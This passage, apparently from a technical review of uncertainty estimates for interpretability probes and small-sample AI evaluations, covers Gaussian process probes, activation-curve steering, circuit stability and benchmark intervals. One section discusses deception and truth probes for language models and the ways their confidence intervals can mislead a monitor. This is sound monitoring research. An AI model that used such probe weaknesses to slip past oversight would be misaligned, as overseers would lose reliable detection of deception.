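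The researchers next made concepts fuzzy by randomly flipping positive colour labels for the 64-class network to negative, so that a truly positive input kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They gave the probes between 2 and 128 labelled examples and compared them with the bootstrap ensemble of 100 linear probes. At every data set size, the Gaussian process probe's judged probabilities correlated more strongly with the true label probabilities than the ensemble's did.

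At a true probability of 0.5, about half of the ensemble's predictions for positive inputs were between 0.8 and 1 and the other half between 0 and 0.2, so their average was near 0.5 even though hardly any individual prediction was. The Gaussian process probe's predictions moved closer to 0.5 as it received more labels, and its alea rose towards the correct value of 0.69. Even at a true probability of 0.25, the probe's AUROC stayed close to 1 because truly positive inputs still scored higher than negative ones. Its accuracy was only about 50% because it gave most positive inputs a probability below 0.5, which was correct given the flipped labels.

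This is good evidence that the method separates fuzzy concepts from unlearned ones better than the bootstrap does, but weaker evidence about calibration. The researchers had set the true label probability, so they could have counted how often their intervals contained it, but they reported correlations and scatter plots instead.

The last experiment tested whether the probes could flag unfamiliar inputs. For the 64-class network, the queries were 1,024 scenes from 3D Shapes and 1,024 images of random pixels. The researchers repeated the test with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and CoCa. They built ten two-class tasks, such as dogs against snakes and cats against birds. For each task, they gave the probe up to 18 labelled photographs, then tested whether it could distinguish 128 new photographs of the same two classes from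 128 images of random noise. The score was the negative of the latent variance. The Gaussian process probe did about as well as the best alternative on each task. The alternatives included the ensemble, a nearest-neighbour method and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average of a class relative to the spread of the data.

Random noise is an easy case, however, because it resembles no photograph. A monitor in use is more likely to encounter inputs that partly resemble its training examples, so a fairer test of a dog-and-cat probe would use photographs of wolves or sketches of dogs. The cosine kernel's linearity and its insensitivity to vector length could matter more on those inputs.

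### The olive and the blicket

Wang and colleagues return at the end of their method section to the fuzzy concept *fruit*, and contrast it with an invented word. Suppose someone sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket". Is an olive on a tree also a blicket? The published results are these:

| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
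| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The probability in the fruit row is close to the share of people who call an olive a fruit, roughly 60%. The blicket row is harder to accept, because the probe returned 91% with an episteme of 0.49. Wang and colleagues hold that a probe shouldn't return a probability near 0 or 1 when its episteme is low, and they describe a person as perhaps 60% sure in this situation. In the appendix they report that extreme judged probabilities never came with low episteme in the label-flipping experiment, but the olive table seems to contain such a case.

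In the worked example, one positive label at a cosine of 0.7 gives a judged probability of 0.91 and an alea of 0.22, which are the published values. The 95% interval for p runs from 0.46 to 1.00, so p is still very uncertain. The example suggests that the estimate is high because the prior favours extreme probabilities and the strength of 5 magnifies the single label. With a flat prior and a strength of 1, the same label at the same cosine gives 0.58. One can defend 0.91 as the correct conclusion from the original prior, but it depends mainly on the researcher's settings.

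The published episteme figures also do not match the definition. Judged probability and alea together approximately determine the latent mean and variance. For fruit, these are about 0.3 and 0.48, which gives a negative entropy of p of about 0.5. For the blicket, the negative entropy is about 1.5. The definition therefore ranks the two concepts in the opposite order from the published table. The published numbers are much closer to the logarithm of the ratio of prior to posterior latent variance, which is 2.3 for fruit and 0.4 for the blicket.

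The definition goes wrong because p can't exceed 1. When the latent mean is large, most of the posterior for p lies in a small range just below 1, and its entropy falls even if the latent variance has hardly changed. In the worked table, episteme rises from 0.05 to 1.5 between cosines of 0 and 0.7, though the latent variance falls only from 4.80 to 3.11. Extreme estimates would therefore tend to have high episteme even when data are sparse, and the rule against extreme estimates at low episteme would rarely apply. The latent variance is the better warning of sparse data, and Wang and colleagues used it to detect unfamiliar inputs.

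### Errors that the settings build in

The strength setting s changes the width of the error bar. With s = 5, one label counts as five, so one positive and one negative label at the same activation give a 95% interval for p of 0.25 to 0.75. In the first section, ordinary updating from a flat prior took five labels of each sort to give nearly the same interval. A single positive label gives an interval at its own activation of 0.92 to 1.00 with s = 5 and 0.50 to 0.99 with s = 1. Wang and colleagues advise users to inspect the resulting distributions and pick a suitable strength. This is a reasonable way to state prior beliefs, but a width chosen by eye needs checking against data before it is read as a 95% interval.

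More labels do not always correct the estimate, because every positive label adds the same two pseudo-observations, whose noise variances differ greatly. Suppose one activation has 100 labels, 75 of them positive. With the experiments' settings, the formulas give a judged probability of about 0.69 and a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.73, which excludes the positive share of 0.75. As the number of labels grows, the interval narrows around 0.69. Similarly, a true share of 60% leads to an estimate of 0.57. The published figure for the olive as fruit is also 0.57, although the reason there may be different.

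This bias disappears when exactly half the labels are positive, the condition Wang and colleagues examined most closely. Their correlation coefficients could not have revealed it in other conditions, because estimates can correlate strongly with the true values even when they are all too close to 0.5. The probe's interval can therefore be both narrow and wrong for a fuzzy concept with many labels. The method is most useful for showing where a small set of labels provides hardly any information, which is the use Wang and colleagues emphasise.

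### Bayesian probes for language models

The method needs only activations and labels, so it isn't specific to images, and with a few hundred labels it takes little compute. But as of October 2026 there appears to be no published Gaussian process probe for deception, harmful intent or a similar safety-relevant concept in a language model, and little work of any kind that puts a Bayesian error bar on a concept probe. *Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (2025) uses a similar method. It fits a Gaussian process classifier to a network's internal vectors and returns a posterior variance for each of three concepts, but the network aligns three-dimensional scans and the concepts are causes of error such as sensor noise.

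Several Bayesian methods use a language model's activations to measure how likely the model is to be right. The clearest example is *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, in which Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted two Bayesian linear regressions to each neuron they studied. Both regressions predicted the change in the neuron's activation from the previous layer, but one was fitted on questions the model had answered correctly and the other on questions it had answered wrongly. For a new question, they computed how probable the observed activations were under each regression, then combined these results across neurons to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

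The training set had 99,842 multiple-choice questions, and the tests covered four models with three to eight billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.650 for the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. Applying the final step to the raw activations, without Bayesian regression, also gave 0.829. On the other three models, the best Bayesian version beat the raw activations by at most about 0.001. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the activations. The training set of nearly 100,000 labelled questions was also far from the sparse data for which a posterior over weights matters most.

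Related papers share this target. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trains "uncertainty probes" to predict whether an answer was correct. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) applies a method called GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, using about 12 million recorded activations, to estimate the network's own predictive uncertainty. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies a Gaussian process classifier to the answers of a model that reads both images and text. The classifier estimates whether several generated answers are similar. Its standard deviation describes its own uncertainty and helps to flag unsafe predictions, but the purpose is still to decide how far to trust the model's answers.

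Researchers who probe language models for deception mostly fit a single set of weights. The linear probes for sabotage and falsehood in *Telling FIBS* (2026) minimise logistic loss separately at each of six layers and have no posterior. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for its best probe for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.998 to 1.0. That interval describes the probe's average performance on a test set. It can't show whether a particular response resembles anything in the training data, which someone monitoring the model would need to know.

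*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains each probe from 100 random starting points and keeps the best one. Its intervals show how much the test error would vary if the researchers repeated this with 100 new starting points. That variation was larger than the test-set noise in the study, but the intervals, like the bootstrap, miss errors that all the refits share.

Work on *concept activation vectors* comes closer to a Bayesian error bar for a concept. A concept activation vector is the direction in activation space that separates examples of a concept from other inputs, usually taken from the weights of a linear classifier. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. They confirmed this on four kinds of data sets.

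The vector helps to test whether a network uses a concept. One computes how fast a class score, such as the score for *zebra*, rises as the activation moves along the vector for *stripes*. The usual procedure counts the share of zebra images for which this slope is positive. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that a slope close to zero can change sign whenever someone redraws the examples, and that the resulting instability need not disappear as N grows. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a posterior probability:

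probability that the true slope is positive = Φ(S/τ)

S is the estimated slope, τ is its standard deviation due to the finite set of examples, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The formula assumes Gaussian errors and a flat prior for the true slope. An estimate one standard deviation above zero counts as 0.84, instead of 1 as in the usual count, and an estimate of exactly zero counts as 0.5.

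Like the Gaussian process probe, this method quantifies uncertainty about the measurement, but it measures a concept's influence on the output rather than its presence in an input. If a concept has no influence, redrawing the examples would give probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, however many examples there were, so a single value of 0.9 is weak evidence of influence. Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on an image network with photographs of birds.

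A Gaussian process probe for deception would still depend on choices that its posterior treats as fixed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds that 100 labelled examples per class are enough to fit a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 language models. Directions extracted in two ways both separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but the one taken from the last token of a prompt was nearly perpendicular to the one taken from the largest activations across the prompt, even at the same layer. A posterior for either direction could be narrow and still exclude the other, because it treats the extraction method as fixed.

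Labels can also leave the concept itself ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes trained only on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In those contexts, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the labels fit a probe for either one equally well. When the task calls for deception, the two answers differ, and the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1, so a value of 0.37 for truth implies 0.63 for the prescribed answer. More labels from truthful contexts would narrow a Gaussian process probe's posterior without resolving which concept it had learned. Labels from contexts where the true and prescribed answers differ would resolve that ambiguity.

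## Continuous features, and features that change when the analysis is rerun

A yes-or-no probe estimates one probability for each input. Networks also represent ordered quantities, such as weekdays, ages or the mean of a distribution, and recent work describes these representations as curves in activation space. Researchers know where such a curve lies only at the values they have labelled, and have to interpolate the rest.

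### Curves through a few averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the activation at layer 28 and reduced it to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer.

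| Task | Prompts | Averages | Prompts per average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| Months | 84 | 12 | 7 |
| Letters | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| Ages | 909 | 91 | About 10 |

A cubic spline joins the averages, with one cubic polynomial between each pair of neighboring averages and matching slopes and second derivatives where the polynomials meet. The researchers used a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

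The spline passes exactly through each average, however noisy that average is. If activations for the same answer have standard deviation s, an average over n prompts has a standard error of about s/√n, which is 0.71s for a letter and 0.32s for an age. The fit returns a single curve without an error bar. The standard errors that Wurgaft and colleagues report for steering measure variation across pairs of start and end points.

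Their steering experiments test the interpolation indirectly. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one answer to another and let the model finish its computation. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas along a straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. For weekdays, the total distance from the model's natural outputs was 0.34 ± 0.03 along the curve and 0.93 ± 0.11 along the line.

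They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. This is good evidence that the curve is better than a line, but it doesn't measure how far off the curve might be at a given point. No prompt has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so there is no natural activation there to compare the curve with.

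A continuous quantity allows a direct check. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The researchers computed average activations for nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation held at 100, and fitted a spline through them. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along the spline kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

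They also trained a linear classifier to tell the nine means apart, which gives one weight vector per mean, and tested whether they could interpolate the vector for 350. One of their formulas weights the known vectors by G⁻¹k, where G holds the cosines between the known vectors and k holds the similarities of the new vector to each of them. This has the form of a Gaussian process posterior mean without noise. However, they set k to the average of the rows of G for 300 and 400, so G⁻¹ cancels and the formula reduces to linear interpolation, the average of the vectors for 300 and 400. A Gaussian process would compute k from a kernel and also return a variance.

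In another test, the interpolation clearly failed. Sarfati and colleagues had one curve along which only the mean varied and another along which only the standard deviation varied, crossing at a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. They predicted the averages for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the displacements along the two curves, but these predictions did not match the actual averages.

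An error bar could have missed this failure completely. Adding displacements corresponds to a Gaussian process whose kernel is the sum of one kernel for the mean and one for the standard deviation. With noise-free averages on both curves, that process determines the value at their combination exactly and gives it a posterior variance of zero. If we multiply the two kernels instead, the posterior standard deviation is

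v√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here v is the prior standard deviation, a is the prior correlation between function values at the new mean and at 500, and b is the corresponding correlation for the standard deviation. With squared exponential kernels, the error bar one length scale away in both directions is 0.63v. If the researcher instead assumes that the two effects add, the same averages give an error bar of zero.

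### An illustration: error bars for the same spline

This calculation is an illustration, not a result from these papers. A cubic spline is the posterior mean of a particular Gaussian process, as Rasmussen and Williams explain in their textbook. The prior treats the curve's second derivative as white noise of intensity q and leaves the curve's overall level and slope unconstrained. We can therefore keep the kind of curve the papers use and add the posterior variance.

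Suppose that one coordinate of the activation traces half a sine wave of height 1 as the mean goes from 300 to 700. We observe it without noise at the nine means and measure distance in steps of 50. The standard estimate of q is the integral of the spline's squared second derivative divided by n − 2, which gives 0.0136 here. Beyond the last average, the spline continues in a straight line, and at a distance of h steps the posterior variance is

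q(0.289h² + h³/3)

The term in h² comes from uncertainty about the slope at the last average. The term in h³ allows for new bends after it.

| Mean of the distribution | Spline estimate | Posterior standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 725 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| 750 | −0.39 | 0.09 | −0.38 |
| 800 | −0.79 | 0.23 | −0.71 |
| 900 | −1.57 | 0.59 | −1.00 |

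Between the averages, the error bar is small and adds little. Even if the average at 500 were missing, the standard deviation there would be only about 0.03 for the same q. At 900 the spline is off by 0.57, about one standard deviation, and someone who saw only the curve would have no warning. Repeating the calculation for every coordinate, each with its own q, gives a tube around the curve that is narrow between 300 and 700 and widens quickly outside that range. A loop such as the week has no ends, so its tube would widen only where a day is missing.

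Nine averages leave only seven degrees of freedom for estimating q, so a 95% interval for the correct width runs from about 0.7 to 2 times the stated one. The prior also assumes the curve is equally rough everywhere. Sarfati and colleagues clamp their numbers to the range 0 to 999, and at a mean of 900 about 16% of the draws would hit the upper limit. The activations could change direction there for a reason that data from means between 300 and 700 would not reveal.

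### Learned geometries with some uncertainty

One can also learn the geometry from all the recorded activations instead of fitting a curve through averages. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) did this for the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues, training a neural network so that distances between its codes match differences between the model's outputs. The paper compared the resulting paths with two baselines, the spline and a straight line. Outputs along the learned paths stayed closer to the model's natural outputs than those of the better baseline, by a factor of 12 on weekdays and 2.4 on months, but the method did worse on letters and ages.

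The weekday data contained 1,029 prompts but covered only 49 distinct facts, each worded 21 ways. Rewording a question helps average out the effect of wording but adds no new facts. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method also returns a single geometry without an error bar, although its paths can differ considerably from the spline's.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, bring uncertainty in by training a deep ensemble of variational autoencoders on activations for concepts such as power-seeking. Each autoencoder compresses an activation into a few latent coordinates, and its decoder reconstructs the activation from them. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the reconstruction changes with the latent coordinates. JᵀJ then converts a small latent step into a squared distance in activation space, and the researchers average JᵀJ across the ensemble.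 With J̄ for the average of J,

average of JᵀJ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + average of (J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄)

The last term lengthens distances where the decoders' slopes differ, which is more likely where data are sparse. Decoders that differ only by a constant shift add nothing to it. Separately trained autoencoders can also assign different coordinates to the same activation, so averaging at one set of coordinates can mix unrelated activations. Raval and colleagues do not describe a step that aligns the coordinates.

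They used these distances to test whether activation space is flat. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they divided the shortest distance under the averaged JᵀJ by the straight distance between the latent coordinates, and took ratios far above 1 as evidence against flatness. But the two distances have different units, so a perfectly flat decoder that stretches every latent distance fivefold would give a ratio of 5. The steering also uses a separate method, fitted once, instead of the ensemble, so the steered outputs have no error bars.

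*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025) proposes GroVE, a method that uses a Gaussian process to supply uncertainty for embeddings, the single vectors that models such as CLIP produce from an image or a caption. GroVE leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits a *Gaussian process latent variable model* to its embeddings. Unlike ordinary Gaussian process regression, where the inputs are known, this model treats each item's input as an unknown position in a low-dimensional space. Training finds these positions along with the function that maps them to embeddings. GroVE uses one such space for images and text, and trains it both to reconstruct the embeddings and to align images with matching captions. It outputs a distribution instead of a single vector.

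Venkataramanan and colleagues report that GroVE achieves state-of-the-art calibration on tasks that include visual question answering and matching images to text. This shows that a Gaussian process on top of a frozen network can produce useful uncertainty estimates. However, they developed GroVE to address aleatory uncertainty, which arises because many captions can fit one image. Good calibration on matching tasks doesn't establish that the Gaussian process's spread would cover the error in a curve fitted to a few labelled averages.

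### When the features themselves change

A posterior fitted to activations or features treats their coordinates as fixed, but researchers often estimate those coordinates from the same small data set. For example, the PCA subspace for the weekday curve comes from 49 prompts, which can vary in at most 48 directions, fewer than the 64 dimensions specified in the method. A posterior for the curve leaves out the error in estimating that subspace.

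The problem is larger for *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn a long list of directions, called features, and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features per input, depended more on the seed than an older type that penalises total feature activity, even at equal sparsity.

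A feature without a counterpart in another run isn't necessarily an artefact. The network may contain more usable directions than one run's feature list can hold, or one run may split a concept that another represents as a single feature. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A Gaussian process fitted to one feature's activity can still give a narrow and correct posterior for what that feature responds to, but this posterior provides no evidence that retraining would find the feature again.

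Concept activation vectors vary between runs because each run draws different random comparison examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vector's variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples. In many dimensions, the cosine between two independent estimates is roughly 1/(1 + r), where r is the total variance divided by the squared length of the average vector. If two analysts who each draw 50 comparison examples get vectors with a cosine of 0.5, then 200 examples would raise it to about 0.8 and 800 to about 0.94. Increasing N does not remove error caused by a small or unrepresentative set of examples of the concept itself.

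A *circuit* is a set of connections inside a network that is supposed to account for the network's behaviour on a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) treat the discovered circuit as an estimate with a variance. They study EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how strongly each connection affects the output, then applies a cutoff to keep the connections with the highest scores. They resampled the inputs, paraphrased the prompts, varied the method's settings and injected noise into the causal analysis. The circuits varied considerably in structure and were sensitive to the settings. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report these stability measurements.

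The cutoff helps explain how small errors in the scores can change the circuit. If the errors are normally distributed and the cutoff is fixed, a connection whose true score is one standard error above the cutoff appears in 84% of runs, and in both of two independent runs 71% of the time. For a connection whose true score is at the cutoff, these figures are 50% and 25%. Unlike a drawing of a single circuit, an error bar on each score would show which connections are borderline.

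### What to resample

Each rerun exposes only the variation in what the researcher changes.

| What to change | What to keep fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: draw new prompts, images or comparison examples | Labelling rule, seed, settings | Dependence on the examples that happened to be in the sample |
| Labels: ask other people to label the same inputs | Inputs, seed, settings | Disagreement and mistakes in labelling |
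| Seeds: retrain from new starting weights | Inputs, labels, settings | Dependence on how training happened to go |
| Wording and settings: paraphrase the prompts, move the cutoff, use another layer | The underlying questions and their answers | Dependence on the analyst's choices |

If researchers can collect new inputs, that is better than bootstrapping the old ones. When several prompts word the same fact differently, the bootstrap should resample whole facts rather than individual prompts. Otherwise it would treat the 1,029 weekday prompts as 1,029 independent observations. Changing the seed is informative only if the method uses one. A spline through fixed averages gives the same curve every time, so its stability across seeds is not evidence that the curve is correct.

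To combine this variation with a posterior, choose a quantity that has the same meaning in every run, such as the probability that a concept applies to a particular input. Individual sparse autoencoder features don't qualify, since many have no counterpart in the next run. With equal weight on each run,

total variance = average posterior variance + variance of the posterior means

Suppose five retrainings give estimates of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05. The posterior variance is 0.0025 and the variance between runs is 0.0125, so the combined standard deviation is 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 from any single run. The standard deviation between runs is also uncertain, because five runs are a small sample. If the estimates are normally distributed, its 95% interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated value.

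## Scores that rest on few test items

Evaluation scores, like probes, can rest on few observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists benchmarks with 15 competition mathematics problems, 75 machine-learning contests, and about 300 advanced mathematics problems divided among 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. Expert-written questions are expensive, so tests of advanced abilities tend to be short. At these sizes, the usual error bar for a score can be badly wrong, but simple alternatives do much better. Evaluators can also use information from similar inputs or other models' results, and the error bar then depends on how they use it.

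### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers a share p̂ of N questions correctly. The standard 95% interval for its accuracy is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

This interval relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the paper's title), by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. If the model answers all ten questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. With nine correct, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, although accuracy cannot exceed 1.

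A flat prior avoids both problems. As in the first section, k right and m wrong answers give a Beta(1 + k, 1 + m) posterior, so ten right answers give Beta(11, 1), with a 95% interval of 0.72 to 1.00. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are older and need no prior. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so its coverage is never below the stated level, but it is usually wider than necessary.

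| Right answers | Standard interval | Wilson | Flat prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.19 to 0.81 |

A perfect score on ten questions is therefore compatible with failing more than a quarter of similar questions.

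Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies from a flat distribution, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from tests with all right or all wrong answers, where the standard interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. Under the flat distribution, every number of right answers is equally likely, so the chance of such a result is 2 in 101 with 100 questions and 2 in 11, or 18%, with ten. The bootstrap also fell short, since resampling answers that are all right always gives the same score. The Wilson and flat-prior intervals had close to the correct coverage at every size.

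The main simulation favours the flat prior because it draws the true accuracies from that same distribution, which guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have the correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with accuracies concentrated near 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on short tests, but the excess width disappeared fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

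Correct average coverage doesn't ensure correct coverage at each accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 0.95 gets all ten questions right about 60% of the time. The standard interval misses 0.95 whenever that happens, so its coverage is about 40%. The flat-prior interval contains 0.95 whenever the model gets nine or ten right, so its coverage is 91%, still below the intended 95%. The flat-prior interval improves most on the standard one for models whose true accuracy is close to 1.

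The standard interval can also overstate the evidence that two models differ. If one model gets ten of ten right and another gets seven of ten, the standard interval for the difference in accuracy is 0.02 to 0.58. This excludes zero, partly because the perfect score contributes no variance. With flat priors, the probability that the first model is better is 95.5%, below the 97.5% needed for a central 95% interval to exclude zero. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference.

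### Questions about the same text

All these intervals assume the answers are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each passage its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution around the model's overall accuracy θ. A small d means accuracy varies a lot between passages.

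In this simulation, two answers about the same passage have a correlation of 1/(1 + d). With q questions per passage, the average of N answers is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (q − 1)/(1 + d))

If d = 1, a hundred questions on ten passages give about as much information as 18 independent questions. Adding passages therefore helps more than adding questions about the same passages. A common correction to the standard error accounts for this grouping, but its intervals were still too narrow on small datasets. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each passage had the correct coverage at every dataset size.

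### Accuracy as a surface

A classifier may have a high overall accuracy and still fail on blurred photographs of people in hats. In *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi (2021) proposed the Attributed Accuracy Assay, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy at every combination of chosen attributes. One task was to label celebrity photographs as male or female. Twelve yes-or-no attributes, such as hat, glasses and blur, gave 4,096 combinations, so 2,000 labelled photographs would leave more than half of the combinations without a photograph. The other task was to recognise ten kinds of animal against different backgrounds, with 320 combinations.

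One could compute a separate Beta posterior for each combination, but most would stay close to the prior. A Gaussian process lets similar combinations inform each other. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, Piratla and colleagues use Gaussian processes for the two parameters of a Beta distribution instead of for the accuracy itself:

accuracy at combination a ~ Beta(ms, (1 − m)s)

m = 1/(1 + exp(−f(a))), s = log(1 + exp(g(a)))

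The functions f and g each have a Gaussian process prior with a squared exponential kernel. A small neural network learns to compute the kernel's input vectors from the attributes. The Beta distribution has mean m and variance m(1 − m)/(s + 1), so it narrows as the scale s grows, and s works like a number of labels. The posterior has no exact formula, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian.

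This plain version gives nearly the same scale to combinations with one label and combinations with twenty. The probability that a single answer is right is m, whatever the value of s, so one label provides no evidence about the scale. A combination with one label gets its s from the prior and from similar combinations. When a combination has many labels and m matches the observed share of right answers, the likelihood keeps rising with s, so the fitted scale is large. Smoothing then carries this large scale over to combinations with very few labels.

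Piratla and colleagues show the effect with ten combinations in a row. The middle four have 20 labels each and the other six have one each. The following table compares the third and fourth combinations. The standard deviations are calculated from the published scales, assuming a mean accuracy of 0.5.

| Labels at the combination | Scale, plain version | Standard deviation | Scale, after the first correction | Standard deviation |
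|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 0.15 |

The correction adds a term to the likelihood that treats the combinations' shares of all the labels as a draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares, with the scales as its parameters. A combination's expected share is then its scale divided by the sum of all the scales, so fitting pushes the scales to follow the label counts, and the error bars widen where labels are few. But the correction sets the widths from the label counts, not from the errors the method makes, so a 95% interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

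A more standard way to include the counts is to use the posterior. Given m and s, a combination with c right answers out of n has the posterior Beta(ms + c, (1 − m)s + n − c), whose scale is s + n. In the example, the scale would be about 12 with one label and 32 with twenty. The paper's variance formula leaves out this update, which may be why the method needs a separate term to account for the label counts.

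The second correction addresses a fitted length scale that is too short. A single label is either 0 or 1, so neighbouring combinations with one label each can appear to differ completely. For combinations with fewer than five labels, Piratla and colleagues therefore average in the observations of the three most similar combinations. In the ten-combination example, this increased the fitted length parameter from 0.68 to 1.87 and reduced the total squared error by 70%. The estimates varied much less between runs but had a larger systematic error. Pooling also counts the same label at several combinations, which could make the posterior too narrow.

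With 2,000 labels, the full method reduced squared error on the 50 least accurate combinations by 31% to 52% across four classifiers, compared with assigning every combination the overall accuracy. That makes it useful for finding weak spots. The average error over all combinations fell less, and for one classifier the overall accuracy was the better guess. Weighting combinations by how often they occur made the overall accuracy the better guess for all four. The paper also claims an average error reduction of 80% over existing methods, but the largest reduction in its main comparison, averaged over combinations, is 36%. More importantly for error bars, the paper reports squared errors but not interval coverage. There is some indirect evidence that the stated variances are informative, because labelling the combinations with the highest stated variance usually reduced the error fastest when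 both corrections were in place.

The method depends on a list of relevant attributes, which Piratla and colleagues note are hard to choose, particularly for text. *BoCoEL* (RenChu Wang, 2024), an open-source tool for testing language models, avoids that step by fitting a Gaussian process over text embeddings of the test items. It uses the Gaussian process to choose which items to run. Its documentation gives no results on error bars. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that also use other models' answers to the same items. Item response theory, for example, gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, which together determine the probability of a right answer.

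### Borrowing from other models' runs

The CollabEval method estimates a new model's average score on a large set of prompts after running the model on only some of them. It uses a table with one row per model and one column per prompt, rather than one per benchmark. Older models have scores for most prompts, and the new model has scores for a random sample.

The method first fills in the new model's missing scores with a low-rank approximation, in which a few numbers per model and per prompt nearly determine the table. It then corrects for errors in these predictions. Let s̄ be the new model's average score on the n prompts it has run, v̄ the average prediction for those prompts, and V̄ the average prediction for all N prompts. The estimate is

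s̄ − λ(v̄ − V̄)

If the sample contains too many easy prompts, v̄ is higher than V̄, and the formula lowers the estimate. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the average prediction is 68% for those 100 (v̄) and 64% for all 1,000 (V̄). With λ = 1, the estimate is 66%.

This works only if the prediction for each prompt the model has run is made without the model's score on that prompt. CollabEval divides these prompts into ten groups and predicts each group from a fit that leaves out that group's scores. It chooses the weight on the predictions, λ, to minimise the variance of the estimate, so useless predictions get a weight near zero and the estimate stays close to the ordinary average.

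The variance formula in the paper simplifies if we write r for the correlation between actual and predicted scores and p = n/N for the share of prompts the model has run. Compared with the standard interval, the width is multiplied by

√(1 − (1 − p)r²)

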